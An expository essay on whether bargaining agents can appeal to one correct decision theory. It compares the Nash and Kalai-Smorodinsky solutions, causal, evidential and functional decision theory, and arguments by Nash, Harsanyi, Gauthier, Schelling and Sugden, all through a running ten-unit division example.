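# Whether Bargaining Agents Can Appeal to One Correct Decision Theory

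## Two bargainers, two standards of rational choice

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies agents who can all gain from an agreement but would each prefer a different one. Decision theory asks what makes a choice rational given what an agent believes and wants. Both subjects are relevant when bargainers judge deals by different standards of rationality. Each may find the other's offer unreasonable, though neither has made a mistake by its own standard. One might reply that at most one of the standards can be correct, so the parties should find out which one it is and divide the gains accordingly. Whether that reply works depends on what each standard is meant to evaluate, because "rational" has several meanings, and a deal can be rational in one sense but not in another.

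### The bargaining problem

The modern treatment begins with the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash had in mind cases such as trade between two nations, or talks between an employer and a union, where two parties can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He described these cases using only payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much an agent wants an outcome. Gambles also have payoffs, and an even chance of two outcomes has a payoff halfway between theirs. A bargaining problem consists of the set of payoff pairs the two agents could reach by agreement, plus the disagreement point, which is the pair they receive if they make no deal. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that either agent can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing, whereas an agreement needs both.

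Suppose two agents, A and B, can reach any pair of nonnegative payoffs (x, y) with x + y ≤ 10 and y ≤ 6. For example, they might be dividing ten units of a good, each worth one unit of payoff to either agent, though B has no use for more than six. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change would benefit one agent without making the other worse off. The split (3, 3) fails this test because it leaves four units unused. A split passes if it allocates all ten units and gives B at most six. These splits form the line from (4, 6) to (10, 0), along which each unit A gains is taken from B. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out only wasteful splits.

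In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) describe two players who want to attend the same concert but differ over which. If Bach gives them payoffs of (3, 2) and Stravinsky gives (2, 3), the situation is symmetric, and every impartial criterion supports tossing a fair coin. If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the criteria favor different outcomes. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, and the coin toss, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), has the largest product of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues call a difference over the principle for selecting among mutually beneficial outcomes normative disagreement. They had in mind machine learning systems that different companies train separately and then set to negotiate. The cap on B's payoff makes the ten-unit problem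 asymmetric too, so the same kind of disagreement can arise there.

### Two bargaining solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from every bargaining problem. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. With a disagreement point of (d₁, d₂), that product is

(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

A and B have disagreement payoffs of zero and divide all ten units between them, so the Nash product is x(10 − x), where x is A's payoff. This is largest at x = 5, so the Nash solution is (5, 5). The cap of six on B's payoff does not affect this result.

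Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed the best-known rival. Their rule starts from the most that each agent could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Call these best payoffs m₁ and m₂. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both agents achieve the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

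(x − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

A could get at most 10 and B at most 6. Setting x/10 equal to y/6, with x + y = 10, gives (6.25, 3.75).

| Solution | A's payoff | B's payoff | Product of gains | A's fraction of its best | B's fraction of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 83% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.25 | 3.75 | 23.4 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Both rules always select a Pareto-optimal outcome, treat the agents alike when the problem is symmetric, and ignore the units in which each agent's payoffs are written. The last property is called scale invariance. In Nash's own illustration, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and the Nash solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but the two numbers are on separate scales, so they don't show that Jack got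 the worse deal. Doubling every figure in Jack's column would not change what he wants, and the rule would select the same swap.

The two rules differ in one axiom. Nash uses contraction independence, often called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice stay the same if some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace it with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up with less if the set of possible deals grows and the other agent's best payoff stays the same. Kıbrıs gives a proof for two agents that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies the three shared properties and contraction independence, and that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies the same three and individual monotonicity. As Rachmilevitch observes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky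 Bargaining Solutions*, a rule with the shared properties therefore cannot satisfy both axioms.

The running example illustrates the first of these axioms, contraction independence. Without the cap on B's payoff, the problem is symmetric, so both rules select (5, 5). The cap eliminates only deals in which B gets more than six, so (5, 5) is still available, and contraction independence requires that it still be selected. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates the axiom because the cap lowers B's best payoff from 10 to 6, and B's share drops as a result.

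A different change to the example illustrates individual monotonicity. If the cap stays and a new arrangement adds the deal (10, 4), along with gambles between it and the old deals, A's best payoff is still 10, but for any positive payoff to A, B can now get at least as much as before and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves from (5, 5) to (10, 4), which gives B one unit less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.25, 3.75) to about (7.86, 4.71), which is better for both agents. Kalai and Smorodinsky had noticed cases of this kind, and *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes their axiom as a remedy for what it calls an idiosyncratic feature of Nash's rule. Which axiom a rational bargainer ought to accept is in dispute.

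There are other candidates besides these two rules. Rachmilevitch describes a family of solutions with one adjustable number, introduced by the economist Joel Sobel. One setting gives the Nash solution, and an extreme setting gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Another setting maximises the sum of the agents' fractions of their best payoffs, which for A and B means (4, 6). As the number varies, the outcome moves along the line between (4, 6) and (6.25, 3.75), so every split in that range results from some rule with all three shared properties.

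The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree in some cases and differ in others. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the candidate will charge on the Union's goods. When the two sides have the same attitude to risk, both rules select a tariff of 0.5. When the candidate is more averse to risk than the Union, the Nash solution is about 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about 0.38. The candidate would then do better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the Union under the Nash rule, and each could cite a respectable theorem to support the rule it prefers.

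A and B are in the same position. A thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the rational one and claims 6.25 of the 10 units. B thinks the Nash solution is and claims 5. The claims total 11.25, so they cannot both be met, and if neither agent gives way, both get nothing. A could find some support in what people generally prefer. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people favoured something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. B could accept that finding and still reply that what people prefer is no guide to what is rational.

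### Theories of rational choice

Bargainers can also disagree at a more basic level, about how an agent should choose. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already left, and the agent may now take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

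Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each act by its expected value, given that the agent chooses it. Someone who one-boxes should be 99% confident that the million is there, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who two-boxes should be 99% confident that the million is not there, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same figures.

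Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box contains the million, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and would be even if the agent could see inside the box. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both boxes.

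The two calculations use the same payoffs and information about the predictor, but they differ in the kind of "if" that connects an act to its outcome. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with two sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stranger claim about what would have happened without Oswald's shot. EDT uses the first kind of "if" and treats the act as evidence. CDT uses the second kind, holding the past fixed and working out what would follow from a different act.

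The disagreement does not depend on a near-perfect predictor. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a general derivation. Let x be the sure prize and z the large one. CDT always favours two-boxing, by exactly x. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of an empty box is higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing by more than x/z. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is a tenth of a percentage point, so a predictor who is right 51% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, is accurate enough. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues, against some philosophers, that someone could face such a choice. It gives a detailed account of how a predictor could achieve significant accuracy, and treats the problem as a way to assess which of the two theories, if either, is correct.

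Logical decision theory (LDT) is a more recent family of theories that treat a choice as the output of a procedure other agents may also run or predict. The agent asks which output would be best. Yudkowsky and Soares propose one member of this family, functional decision theory (FDT). They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which return the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes. It also cooperates with an exact psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000, mutual defection pays each $1,000, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the other player gets nothing. Two CDT agents in that game both defect and get $1,000 each. EDT agents also cooperate, but their reason is that cooperating would be good news about the twin.

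FDT is also updateless, which means an agent following it sticks to the plan that looked best before it learned certain facts, even after learning them. In Arbital's example, a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift into town for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so one who follows CDT or EDT would refuse. The driver foresees this and drives off alone. An updateless traveller pays, because paying was part of the plan that got them out of the desert. The same trait can make an agent stand by a demand after learning that the other side will reject it, so bargainers may race to commit first.

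### Theory, procedure and bargaining solution

When A calls B irrational, A may be objecting to one of several things, such as B's theory of rational choice if A follows CDT and B follows EDT. Such a theory ranks one agent's acts based on that agent's beliefs and preferences.

It may instead be about B's decision procedure, the method B uses to make choices. One follower of EDT might calculate the expected value of every offer, while another relies on rules of thumb that have worked well for it. Even if both calculate, they may have different priors, the degrees of belief an agent has before it receives particular evidence. They would endorse the same definition of a rational choice and still respond differently to the same offer.

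The complaint may instead be about the bargaining solution, which has different inputs: a set of payoff pairs and a disagreement point. It does not depend on the agents' beliefs about each other or the physical details of the negotiation. As Kıbrıs notes, two negotiations with the same payoffs count as the same problem, even if they have little else in common.

CDT, then, has no rule for dividing ten units, and the Nash solution doesn't cover how to act when facing a predictor. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) assumes EDT throughout and studies how agents who reason evidentially might cooperate without any contact. EDT doesn't settle which compromise they should cooperate on, so Treutlein turns to bargaining theory and judges the Nash solution a plausible point for them to converge on. This difficulty doesn't show up in the twin prisoner's dilemma because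 only one outcome there counts as cooperation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the general point that a method for getting agents to an outcome they already agree on may not help when each insists on a different Pareto-optimal outcome.

Decision theory does bear on the split. Suppose that A and B must state their claims simultaneously. If the claims fit within the ten units, each gets what it claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. A is choosing between claiming 6.25 and 5, and expects B to claim either 5 or 3.75. If A claims 5, it gets 5 in either case. Claiming 6.25 succeeds only if B claims 3.75, so it is the better gamble only if the probability that B claims 5 is below 20%.

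Suppose A puts this probability at 10% but also believes that B thinks much as it does, so that A's own firmness would be evidence that B is firm too. Given that A claims 6.25, the probability that B claims 5 is 40%. If A follows CDT, it keeps the probability at 10% whatever it claims, values the higher claim at 0.9 × 6.25 = 5.625, and claims 6.25. If A follows EDT, it uses the 40%, values the higher claim at 0.6 × 6.25 = 3.75, and claims the safe 5. A's claim therefore depends on which theory it follows, even when its beliefs and preferences are the same.

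So which theory A accepts can matter to B. But the 10% and the 40% came from A's opinion of B, not from either theory. If both figures had been 5%, A would have claimed 6.25 under either theory, and if both had been 50%, it would have claimed 5 under either.

### What "objective" would have to mean

A claims 6.25 and B claims 5, and each appeals to a normative standard, meaning whatever an agent uses to judge choices or deals as rational or fair. Could they settle the dispute by finding out which standard is correct? If they disagreed about how many units there are, they could count them. For a correct standard to settle their dispute as a count would, it would have to be objective in a demanding sense.

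There would have to be a fact about which choice is rational that does not depend on what A, B or anyone else endorses. Realism about rationality is the view that there are such facts. A weaker kind of objectivity, in which everyone shares a standard, would also end the quarrel, but A and B do not share one.

A fact that neither bargainer could discover would not help them, so they also need a way of finding it that both can accept without already holding the standard in question. This is difficult because, if A argues for 6.25 from individual monotonicity, B can reject that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar objection about Newcomb's problem. Defenders of two-boxing often say that the predictor merely rewards irrational people, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this cannot by itself serve as an argument against a new theory, since the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational.

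A correct decision theory would also have to settle the bargain. Even if A and B knew for certain that CDT is correct, A's claim on the figures above would still depend on how likely it thinks B is to hold firm. A correct theory would settle the matter only if it included a bargaining solution, or if it constrained the agents' beliefs about each other tightly enough that their claims added up to no more than ten. It would not have to single out one split as uniquely rational.

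Finally, one agent has to give up 1.25 units, and the discovery would have to give that agent a reason to do so. Whether it does depends on what a bargaining solution is for, and Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings. On the first, a solution prescribes an outcome, as an arbitrator does. A could then agree that (5, 5) is the right ruling and still ask why it should take less than it might get by holding out. On the second, which was Nash's own, a solution describes where bargaining between rational agents will in fact end. If the correct solution does that, A needs no further motive to accept 5, because a rational A would never have held out for more.

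## The argument that rational bargainers must reach one split

Nash argued that two fully rational bargainers would reach his solution. His argument is the oldest attempt to settle a bargain by asking what rationality requires, and several later writers rebuilt it on different premises. Each version assumes that the problem has one right answer that both agents can find, and each needs a further condition to identify that answer.

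### From shared rationality to a shared expectation

Nash's 1950 paper starts from an idealisation. Both bargainers are highly rational, they have equal bargaining skill, and each knows the other's preferences in full. Nash then asked how much each should expect to gain from the chance to bargain. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. For any bargaining problem, there is some payoff that a rational agent in A's position should expect, and likewise for B.
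2. Each agent can work out both payoffs, since each knows the problem and knows that the other reasons equally well.
3. The two payoffs must be achievable together, because it is not rational to expect something that cannot happen.
4. Neither agent will settle for less than it rationally expects or hope for more, so they agree on the split that gives both what they expect.

Nash's axioms, rather than these steps, identify the split. They are conditions that any such expectation should meet. But step 1 is already a strong assumption, because A and B might each have a reasonable expectation even if more than one is reasonable.

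Nash returned to the problem in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where he modelled the bargaining itself. The final stage of his model is a game of simultaneous claims like the one A and B faced earlier. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Claims of 6.25 and 3.75 are an equilibrium, because if either agent asked for more, both would get nothing, and if either asked for less, it would get less. But so is every other pair of claims on the line from (4, 6) to (10, 0), such as 5 and 5.

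To choose among these equilibria, Nash blurred the edge of the feasible set. Let h(x, y) be the probability that claims of x and y can both be met. It equals 1 for modest claims and falls quickly towards 0 once the claims exceed what is available. A chooses x to maximise x·h(x, y), and B chooses y to maximise y·h(x, y). At an equilibrium with positive claims, both of these conditions hold:

h + x(∂h/∂x) = 0 and h + y(∂h/∂y) = 0.

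Therefore x(∂h/∂x) = y(∂h/∂y), which is also the condition for maximizing xy along a curve of constant h. As the blur narrows, those curves approach the actual edge of the feasible set, and the equilibrium claims approach the Nash solution, which gives A and B 5 each.

Between the two papers, Nash also changed his account of symmetry, the axiom that agents in symmetric positions get equal payoffs. In 1950 he took it to express equal bargaining skill. By 1953 he saw it as part of what it means for both parties to be rational. He thought sufficiently rational people would not differ in bargaining skill, since the term suggests a talent for duping the other side.

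In some games, far weaker premises are enough. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) studies zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. It considers a rule that labels some of each player's actions plausible, both in the full game and in every smaller game made by deleting actions. The rule must meet two conditions. First, each player must be able to mix its plausible actions without adopting a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Second, plausible actions must stay plausible after the implausible ones are deleted. Neither condition concerns what a player knows about its opponent. For generic zero-sum games, the only rule that meets both conditions labels as plausible exactly the actions the players use in the game's unique equilibrium.

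A and B are not playing a zero-sum game, since both lose if bargaining breaks down. In *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi noted that the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern gives a determinate answer only for two-person zero-sum games and a few other special cases. He proposed adding postulates to get determinate answers for all other games, including bargaining.

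### Harsanyi's postulates

Harsanyi's postulates fall into three groups. The first requires each player to maximise expected utility. The second involves payoff dominance, the idea that rational players do not settle for an outcome when another is better for all of them. The third requires consistency in what rational players expect of each other's strategies. The first two groups leave A and B every split from (4, 6) to (10, 0), so in a bargaining problem the third group must select one.

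The most important of these is a symmetry postulate, which requires the functions that give the two parties' best strategies to have the same mathematical form, with the parties' variables swapped. Harsanyi interpreted this to mean that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to make larger concessions than it would itself make under similar conditions.

To turn this into a prediction, Harsanyi revived a theory that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930. Suppose that A has proposed (6.25, 3.75) and B has proposed (5, 5). If A holds firm, it risks a breakdown to get 6.25 instead of the 5 that B offers. This risk is worth taking if the probability of breakdown is below (6.25 − 5)/6.25, or 20%. B's corresponding limit is (5 − 3.75)/5, or 25%. In Zeuthen's theory, the agent with the lower limit makes the next concession, which here is A. If A comes down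 to 5.5, its limit is about 9% and B's is 10%, so A must concede again, and this continues until A reaches 5.

In general, when A proposes (x₁, y₁) and B proposes (x₂, y₂), with a disagreement point of (0, 0), A's limit is 1 − x₂/x₁ and B's is 1 − y₁/y₂. A's limit is lower exactly when x₁y₁ is less than x₂y₂. So the agent whose proposal has the smaller product of gains always concedes, and concessions stop at the Nash solution.

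But expected utility maximisation does not require the agent with the lower limit to give way. If A thinks there is only a 10% chance that B will refuse to concede, A does better by holding at 6.25. Harsanyi needed the symmetry postulate to rule out that belief. If both agents must follow the same rule, and the rule depends on how much risk each is willing to run, then A cannot expect B to yield in a position where A would not.

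With Reinhard Selten, Harsanyi extended the programme beyond bargaining. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), they tried to pick exactly one equilibrium in every game, so that rational players would always know what to expect. Part of their method is the tracing procedure, in which players start with publicly known probabilities for each other's strategies and revise them by a known rule until their expectations settle on an equilibrium.

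An example in *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005) shows how much such a theory has to add to the players' incentives. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Top-Left pays each player 1, Bottom-Right pays each 7, and the other combinations pay nothing. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects Bottom-Right. Suppose Row also gets a bonus of 8 whenever Column plays Left, and Column gets a bonus of 8 whenever Row plays Top. Neither player can affect its own bonus, so each player's best response to any given move stays the same. But Top-Left now pays each player 9, and the theory selects it instead because it is better for both.

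That selection is debatable. In the altered game, Top gives Row either 9 or 0, while Bottom gives 8 or 7, so a slightly nervous Row would play Bottom. By 1995 Harsanyi, the leading advocate of a unique rational solution, had changed his mind about which solution it was. The new theory he published that year dropped payoff dominance and relied on comparisons of risk, which favour Bottom-Right.

### Gauthier's rational bargain

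In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive moral principles from the agreement that self-interested, rational people would make. He needed that agreement to be unique, because if rational people could reach many different agreements, the derivation would support many moralities and therefore fail.

In Gauthier's account, each party first claims the most it could get without driving the others below their starting points. A claims 10 and B claims 6. These claims are incompatible, so the parties must concede. Gauthier measured each concession as a fraction of what the party stood to gain. At (5, 5), A gives up half of its possible gain and B gives up a sixth. At (6.25, 3.75), each gives up 37.5%. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. For two parties this gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution,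 so Gauthier would side with A.

The two rules agree when given the same starting point, but Gauthier used a different one. He measured gains from a position that neither party had improved by making the other worse off, rather than from whatever would happen if talks collapsed. An agent therefore could not raise its share by threats or prior theft.

Gauthier defends the rule by arguing that everyone wants to concede as little as possible, and that no rational person can expect another to make a concession that they themselves would be unwilling to make in the same position. Harsanyi used nearly the same argument to reach (5, 5). The two disagreed because they measured concessions differently. Zeuthen's limits compare what an agent would lose by accepting the other's offer with what it is currently claiming, while Gauthier's fractions compare an agent's loss with the most it could have gained.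 Being equally rational does not settle which measure A and B should use, so they can agree that neither should concede more than the other and still disagree about who has conceded more.

### Whether symmetry follows from rationality

Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, accepted for the sake of argument that every bargaining problem has an outcome that rational players can recognise as the solution, but he rejected the shared premise that this outcome must be symmetric.

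His test case is two players who may divide $100 as soon as they agree how. Utility is proportional to dollars for both, and both know it. They quickly agree that one will have $80 and the other $20. The player who took $20 expected the other to demand $80, knew that the other expected to get it, and knew that the other knew this. All the beliefs on both sides were true and consistent with one another. An outsider may wonder how the players arrived at such expectations, but cannot point to an intellectual error. If the player who took $20 had insisted on $50, there would have been an error somewhere, but the evidence still would not show whose it was. The only test of rationality available here is whether the players' expectations match, and they can match on an 80–20 split.

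Two players could both come to expect the same uneven split of $100, but Schelling accepted that they would need some clue to bring their expectations together. There are 9,999 ways to divide the money to the penny with something for each player, so they could hardly settle on the same uneven one by reasoning. Equality is one such clue, but so is a report that an earlier pair divided the money 80–20, or a pair of figures somebody left on a blackboard. In a trial he cited, more than forty people tried to name the same positive number without communicating, and about 40% of them named the same one, though they had infinitely many to choose from. Outcomes that attract expectations in this way are now called focal points.

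This gives a different explanation of why the Nash solution appeals to game theorists. When a problem consists only of numbers on a graph, a player who needs to coordinate must look for a mathematically distinctive point, and the Nash solution is one. Schelling saw Nash's blurring device similarly, as a suggestive way to single out a point that logic does not require anyone to use. He also noted that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had proposed a conflicting solution, and concluded that mathematicians may not share enough of a mathematical aesthetic to coordinate by it. A and B, who each have a theorem, face the same problem.

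Schelling also objected to games in which the players' opportunities are perfectly symmetric. Suppose bargaining ends when a bell rings at midnight. Changing an offer takes some minimum time, so there is a last moment at which either player can start to change one, and both must then act without seeing the other's final offer. If that last exchange has a predictable and efficient solution, the hours of talk before it were pointless. Now suppose there is also a turnstile through which a player can leave but not return. The first player to leave can make an offer that suits them on the way out, and the other must accept it or get nothing. Much of real bargaining consists of such moves, and they matter because one party may be better placed to make them.

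Defenders of Nash can reply that bargainers need outside information to settle on an 80–20 split, but not to settle on an equal split of a symmetric problem. That seems right for problems with no context, but it shows only that symmetry is the best clue available there, not that reason requires it. John Thrasher applied this point to moral philosophy in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice* (2014). Gauthier's theory and theories built on the Nash solution both rely on symmetry to get a unique bargain, and Thrasher argued that symmetry is a substantive constraint that does not follow from rationality. Anyone who used symmetry to derive justice from rational agreement would therefore be assuming part of what they wanted to derive.

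### Beliefs about the other player

Another criticism does not rely on focal points. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) applies the standard theory of individual choice to games without adding anything to it. A player should assign probabilities to the opponent's possible moves and then choose the move with the highest expected utility. The theory does not determine those probabilities. On this view, A does not need a bargaining solution, only an estimate of how likely B is to claim 5.

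Some familiar distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum and other games, then matter less to a player. Whether the game is repeated matters more, because earlier rounds give a player evidence about how its opponent behaves. Aumann and Dreze report that Kadane and Larkey would have players base their probabilities on cognitive psychology and drop equilibrium altogether.

Harsanyi answered in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He wrote that game theory describes what it is to act rationally when all the players expect each other to act rationally, and that setting its solutions aside throws away the information that the players are rational and expect this of one another. He thought the theory could help players form reasonable expectations even when they expect less than complete rationality.

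If A knows only that B maximises its expected payoff, A can rule out very few of B's possible claims. B would sensibly claim 3.75 if it expected A to claim 6.25, 5 if it expected A to claim 5, or 6 if it expected A to claim 4. To conclude that B will claim 5, A must also know that B accepts Harsanyi's other postulates and expects A to accept them. But "rational" then means "follows Harsanyi's theory", and a B who rejects the symmetry postulate is not rational in this sense, however well it pursues its own interests. The reply therefore works for players who already share the theory.

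Kadane and Larkey responded by separating what players ought to do from what they will do, a distinction they developed in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). According to *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (2012), they argued that no principle of rationality obliges a rational player to believe that its opponents are rational, though they did not object to studying how someone should act on the assumption that the opponents maximise expected utility. Opponents' rationality, goals and beliefs are all empirical questions. Two players could each meet every demand of expected utility theory and still not reach an equilibrium.

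Aumann and Dreze identified and repaired a gap in this position. Someone's probability for an event is usually defined by the bets on it that they would accept. This works for the weather, but a bet on what an opponent will do may change the game, as the bonuses for Row and Column did. Aumann and Dreze defined the probabilities without such bets, using a player's preferences among the strategies it actually has, the game's possible outcomes, and lotteries over both. They concluded that consistent choice follows the same logic against an opponent as against nature, and that this doesn't require the opponent's play to be optimal in any sense.

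Kadane and Larkey's proposal also needed a practical method for A to form its probabilities. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes later work that develops one by modelling how an opponent is likely to reach a decision. It also reports that the economist Roger Myerson joined Harsanyi in criticising the approach.

### The assumption of a single rational answer

Suppose, in Harsanyi's favour, that A and B each know that the other is rational, know that they both know this, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality, and Sugden (1991) examined its implications in *Rational Choice*.

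If a game has a unique rational solution, that solution must be a Nash equilibrium, because each player could work out what the other will do and would choose a best reply to it. This does not show that rational players must choose an equilibrium, even when the game has only one. That conclusion also requires the premise that a unique rational solution exists.

Sugden tested that premise on a version of the game Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. If both show heads, the first player wins 2, and if both show tails, the first player wins 1. If they differ, the second player wins 2 when the first has shown heads and 1 when the first has shown tails. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/3. But no belief about the opponent makes showing heads with that probability the only rational choice. If the first player expects the second to show heads with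 probability 1/3, then heads, tails and any mixture of the two have the same expected payoff, and if the first player expects any other probability, one side has a higher expected payoff and the player should show it for certain.

The game theorist Robert Aumann had proposed treating the 1/3 as the right degree of belief for the second player, who is unsure what the first will do. This requires the players to start from a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. Aumann defended this assumption by arguing that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Sugden replied that evidence may leave more than one belief reasonable. Assuming that valid reasoning always leads from given information to one set of beliefs, without showing how, is in his words "just as much an act of faith" as assuming that every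 game has a unique solution. He made a similar objection to the tracing procedure, because Harsanyi and Selten had not shown that rational players must revise their beliefs by that rule or explained where the initial probabilities come from.

Without common priors, common knowledge of rationality implies only that players choose rationalisable strategies. A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best reply to something the opponent might rationally do, which is in turn a best reply to something the player might rationally do, and so on. This barely restricts A and B. A will not claim less than 4, because B can never get more than 6 and so a claim of 4 is safe, but a chain of beliefs can support any claim from 4 to 10. A can claim 6.25 because it expects B to claim 3.75 and thinks B expects A to claim 6.25. B can claim 5 because it expects A to claim 5 and thinks A expects B to claim 5. These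 claims add up to more than the 10 available, so both players get nothing, even though both are rational and their rationality is common knowledge.

Sugden found the same gap in much easier games. In one, two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key. If both press white they win £100 each, if both press red they win £10 each, and otherwise they win nothing. The right key for each depends on which key the other will press, and common knowledge of rationality does not establish which that will be, even though white seems the obvious choice.

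He suggested changing who the advice is for. If a book of every correct recommendation for playing games advises each player separately, the regress begins. If it advises the pair as a team, it can recommend white, which is best for both. Such a book would not help A and B much. As a team they should avoid a breakdown and use all ten units, but they have no shared ranking of (5, 5) and (6.25, 3.75), so the author would need a principle for dividing the gains. The author could print one anyway, and both agents would then know what to expect, but printing the other principle would work just as well.

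### A rationality condition that both solutions violate

Economists are still proposing new conditions for a rational division. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) asked whether an arbitrator could follow the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution while obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational individual choice under risk.

Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. If lotteries are available, both solutions recommend a fair coin toss. But for someone who obeys the axioms, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so the toss can't be better than both. Such an arbitrator may be indifferent between giving the item to one person and tossing a coin, but cannot strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes, as these solutions require.

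Peitler turned this into a condition called no benefit of randomisation. If an outcome is among the best when lotteries are unavailable, it must still be among the best when they become available. The usual extensions of both solutions to problems without lotteries violate it. The condition has no effect when the set of feasible payoffs includes every lottery over its members, as Nash originally assumed, and as Kalai and Smorodinsky did too. Neither solution violates it in the ten-unit problem considered alone.

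Only one rule, the relative utilitarian solution, satisfies this condition together with five other axioms. It is the member of Sobel's family that maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs, with each payoff measured as a fraction of the best that agent could get. It gives 4 to A and 6 to B. On this account, rationality entitles A to 4, which is less than either 6.25 or 5, the two payoffs A was trying to decide between.

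Many would object that when two people have equal claims to an item, a coin toss is better than simply giving it to one of them, because the toss is fairer. Peitler replied that the toss appeals to us for reasons that the theory has set aside. People may value taking part in a fair procedure, in which case a public toss has different payoffs from a secret one. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it protects people from a biased arbitrator. He thought that if the arbitrator is unbiased and the toss is secret, there is little reason to give up rationality for it.

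Someone who accepts all of this can still ask why an agreement between two agents should resemble one agent's choice. A and B can each obey the axioms perfectly while their agreement reflects no single set of preferences. The uniqueness argument also needs a rule that selects one split, and the relative utilitarian rule doesn't always do so. Even in the simple case where two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, every split that uses the whole dollar gives the same sum, so the rule permits all of them, including the one that gives everything to one person.

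### What people do when they bargain

If rational players all expect the same split, perhaps intelligent people with money at stake will tend towards it. Nydegger and Owen tested this in *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), using the same problem that A and B face. Pairs of people divided a dollar, with one person in each pair limited to 60 cents. All ten pairs split the dollar equally, as the Nash solution predicts if money measures utility. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicts 62.5 cents and 37.5 cents. In another version, ten pairs divided 60 chips worth two cents each to one person and one cent each to the other. Neither solution depends on the scale of each person's payoffs, so both predict 30 chips each. But every pair gave 20 chips to the first person and 40 to the second, so that both received 40 cents.

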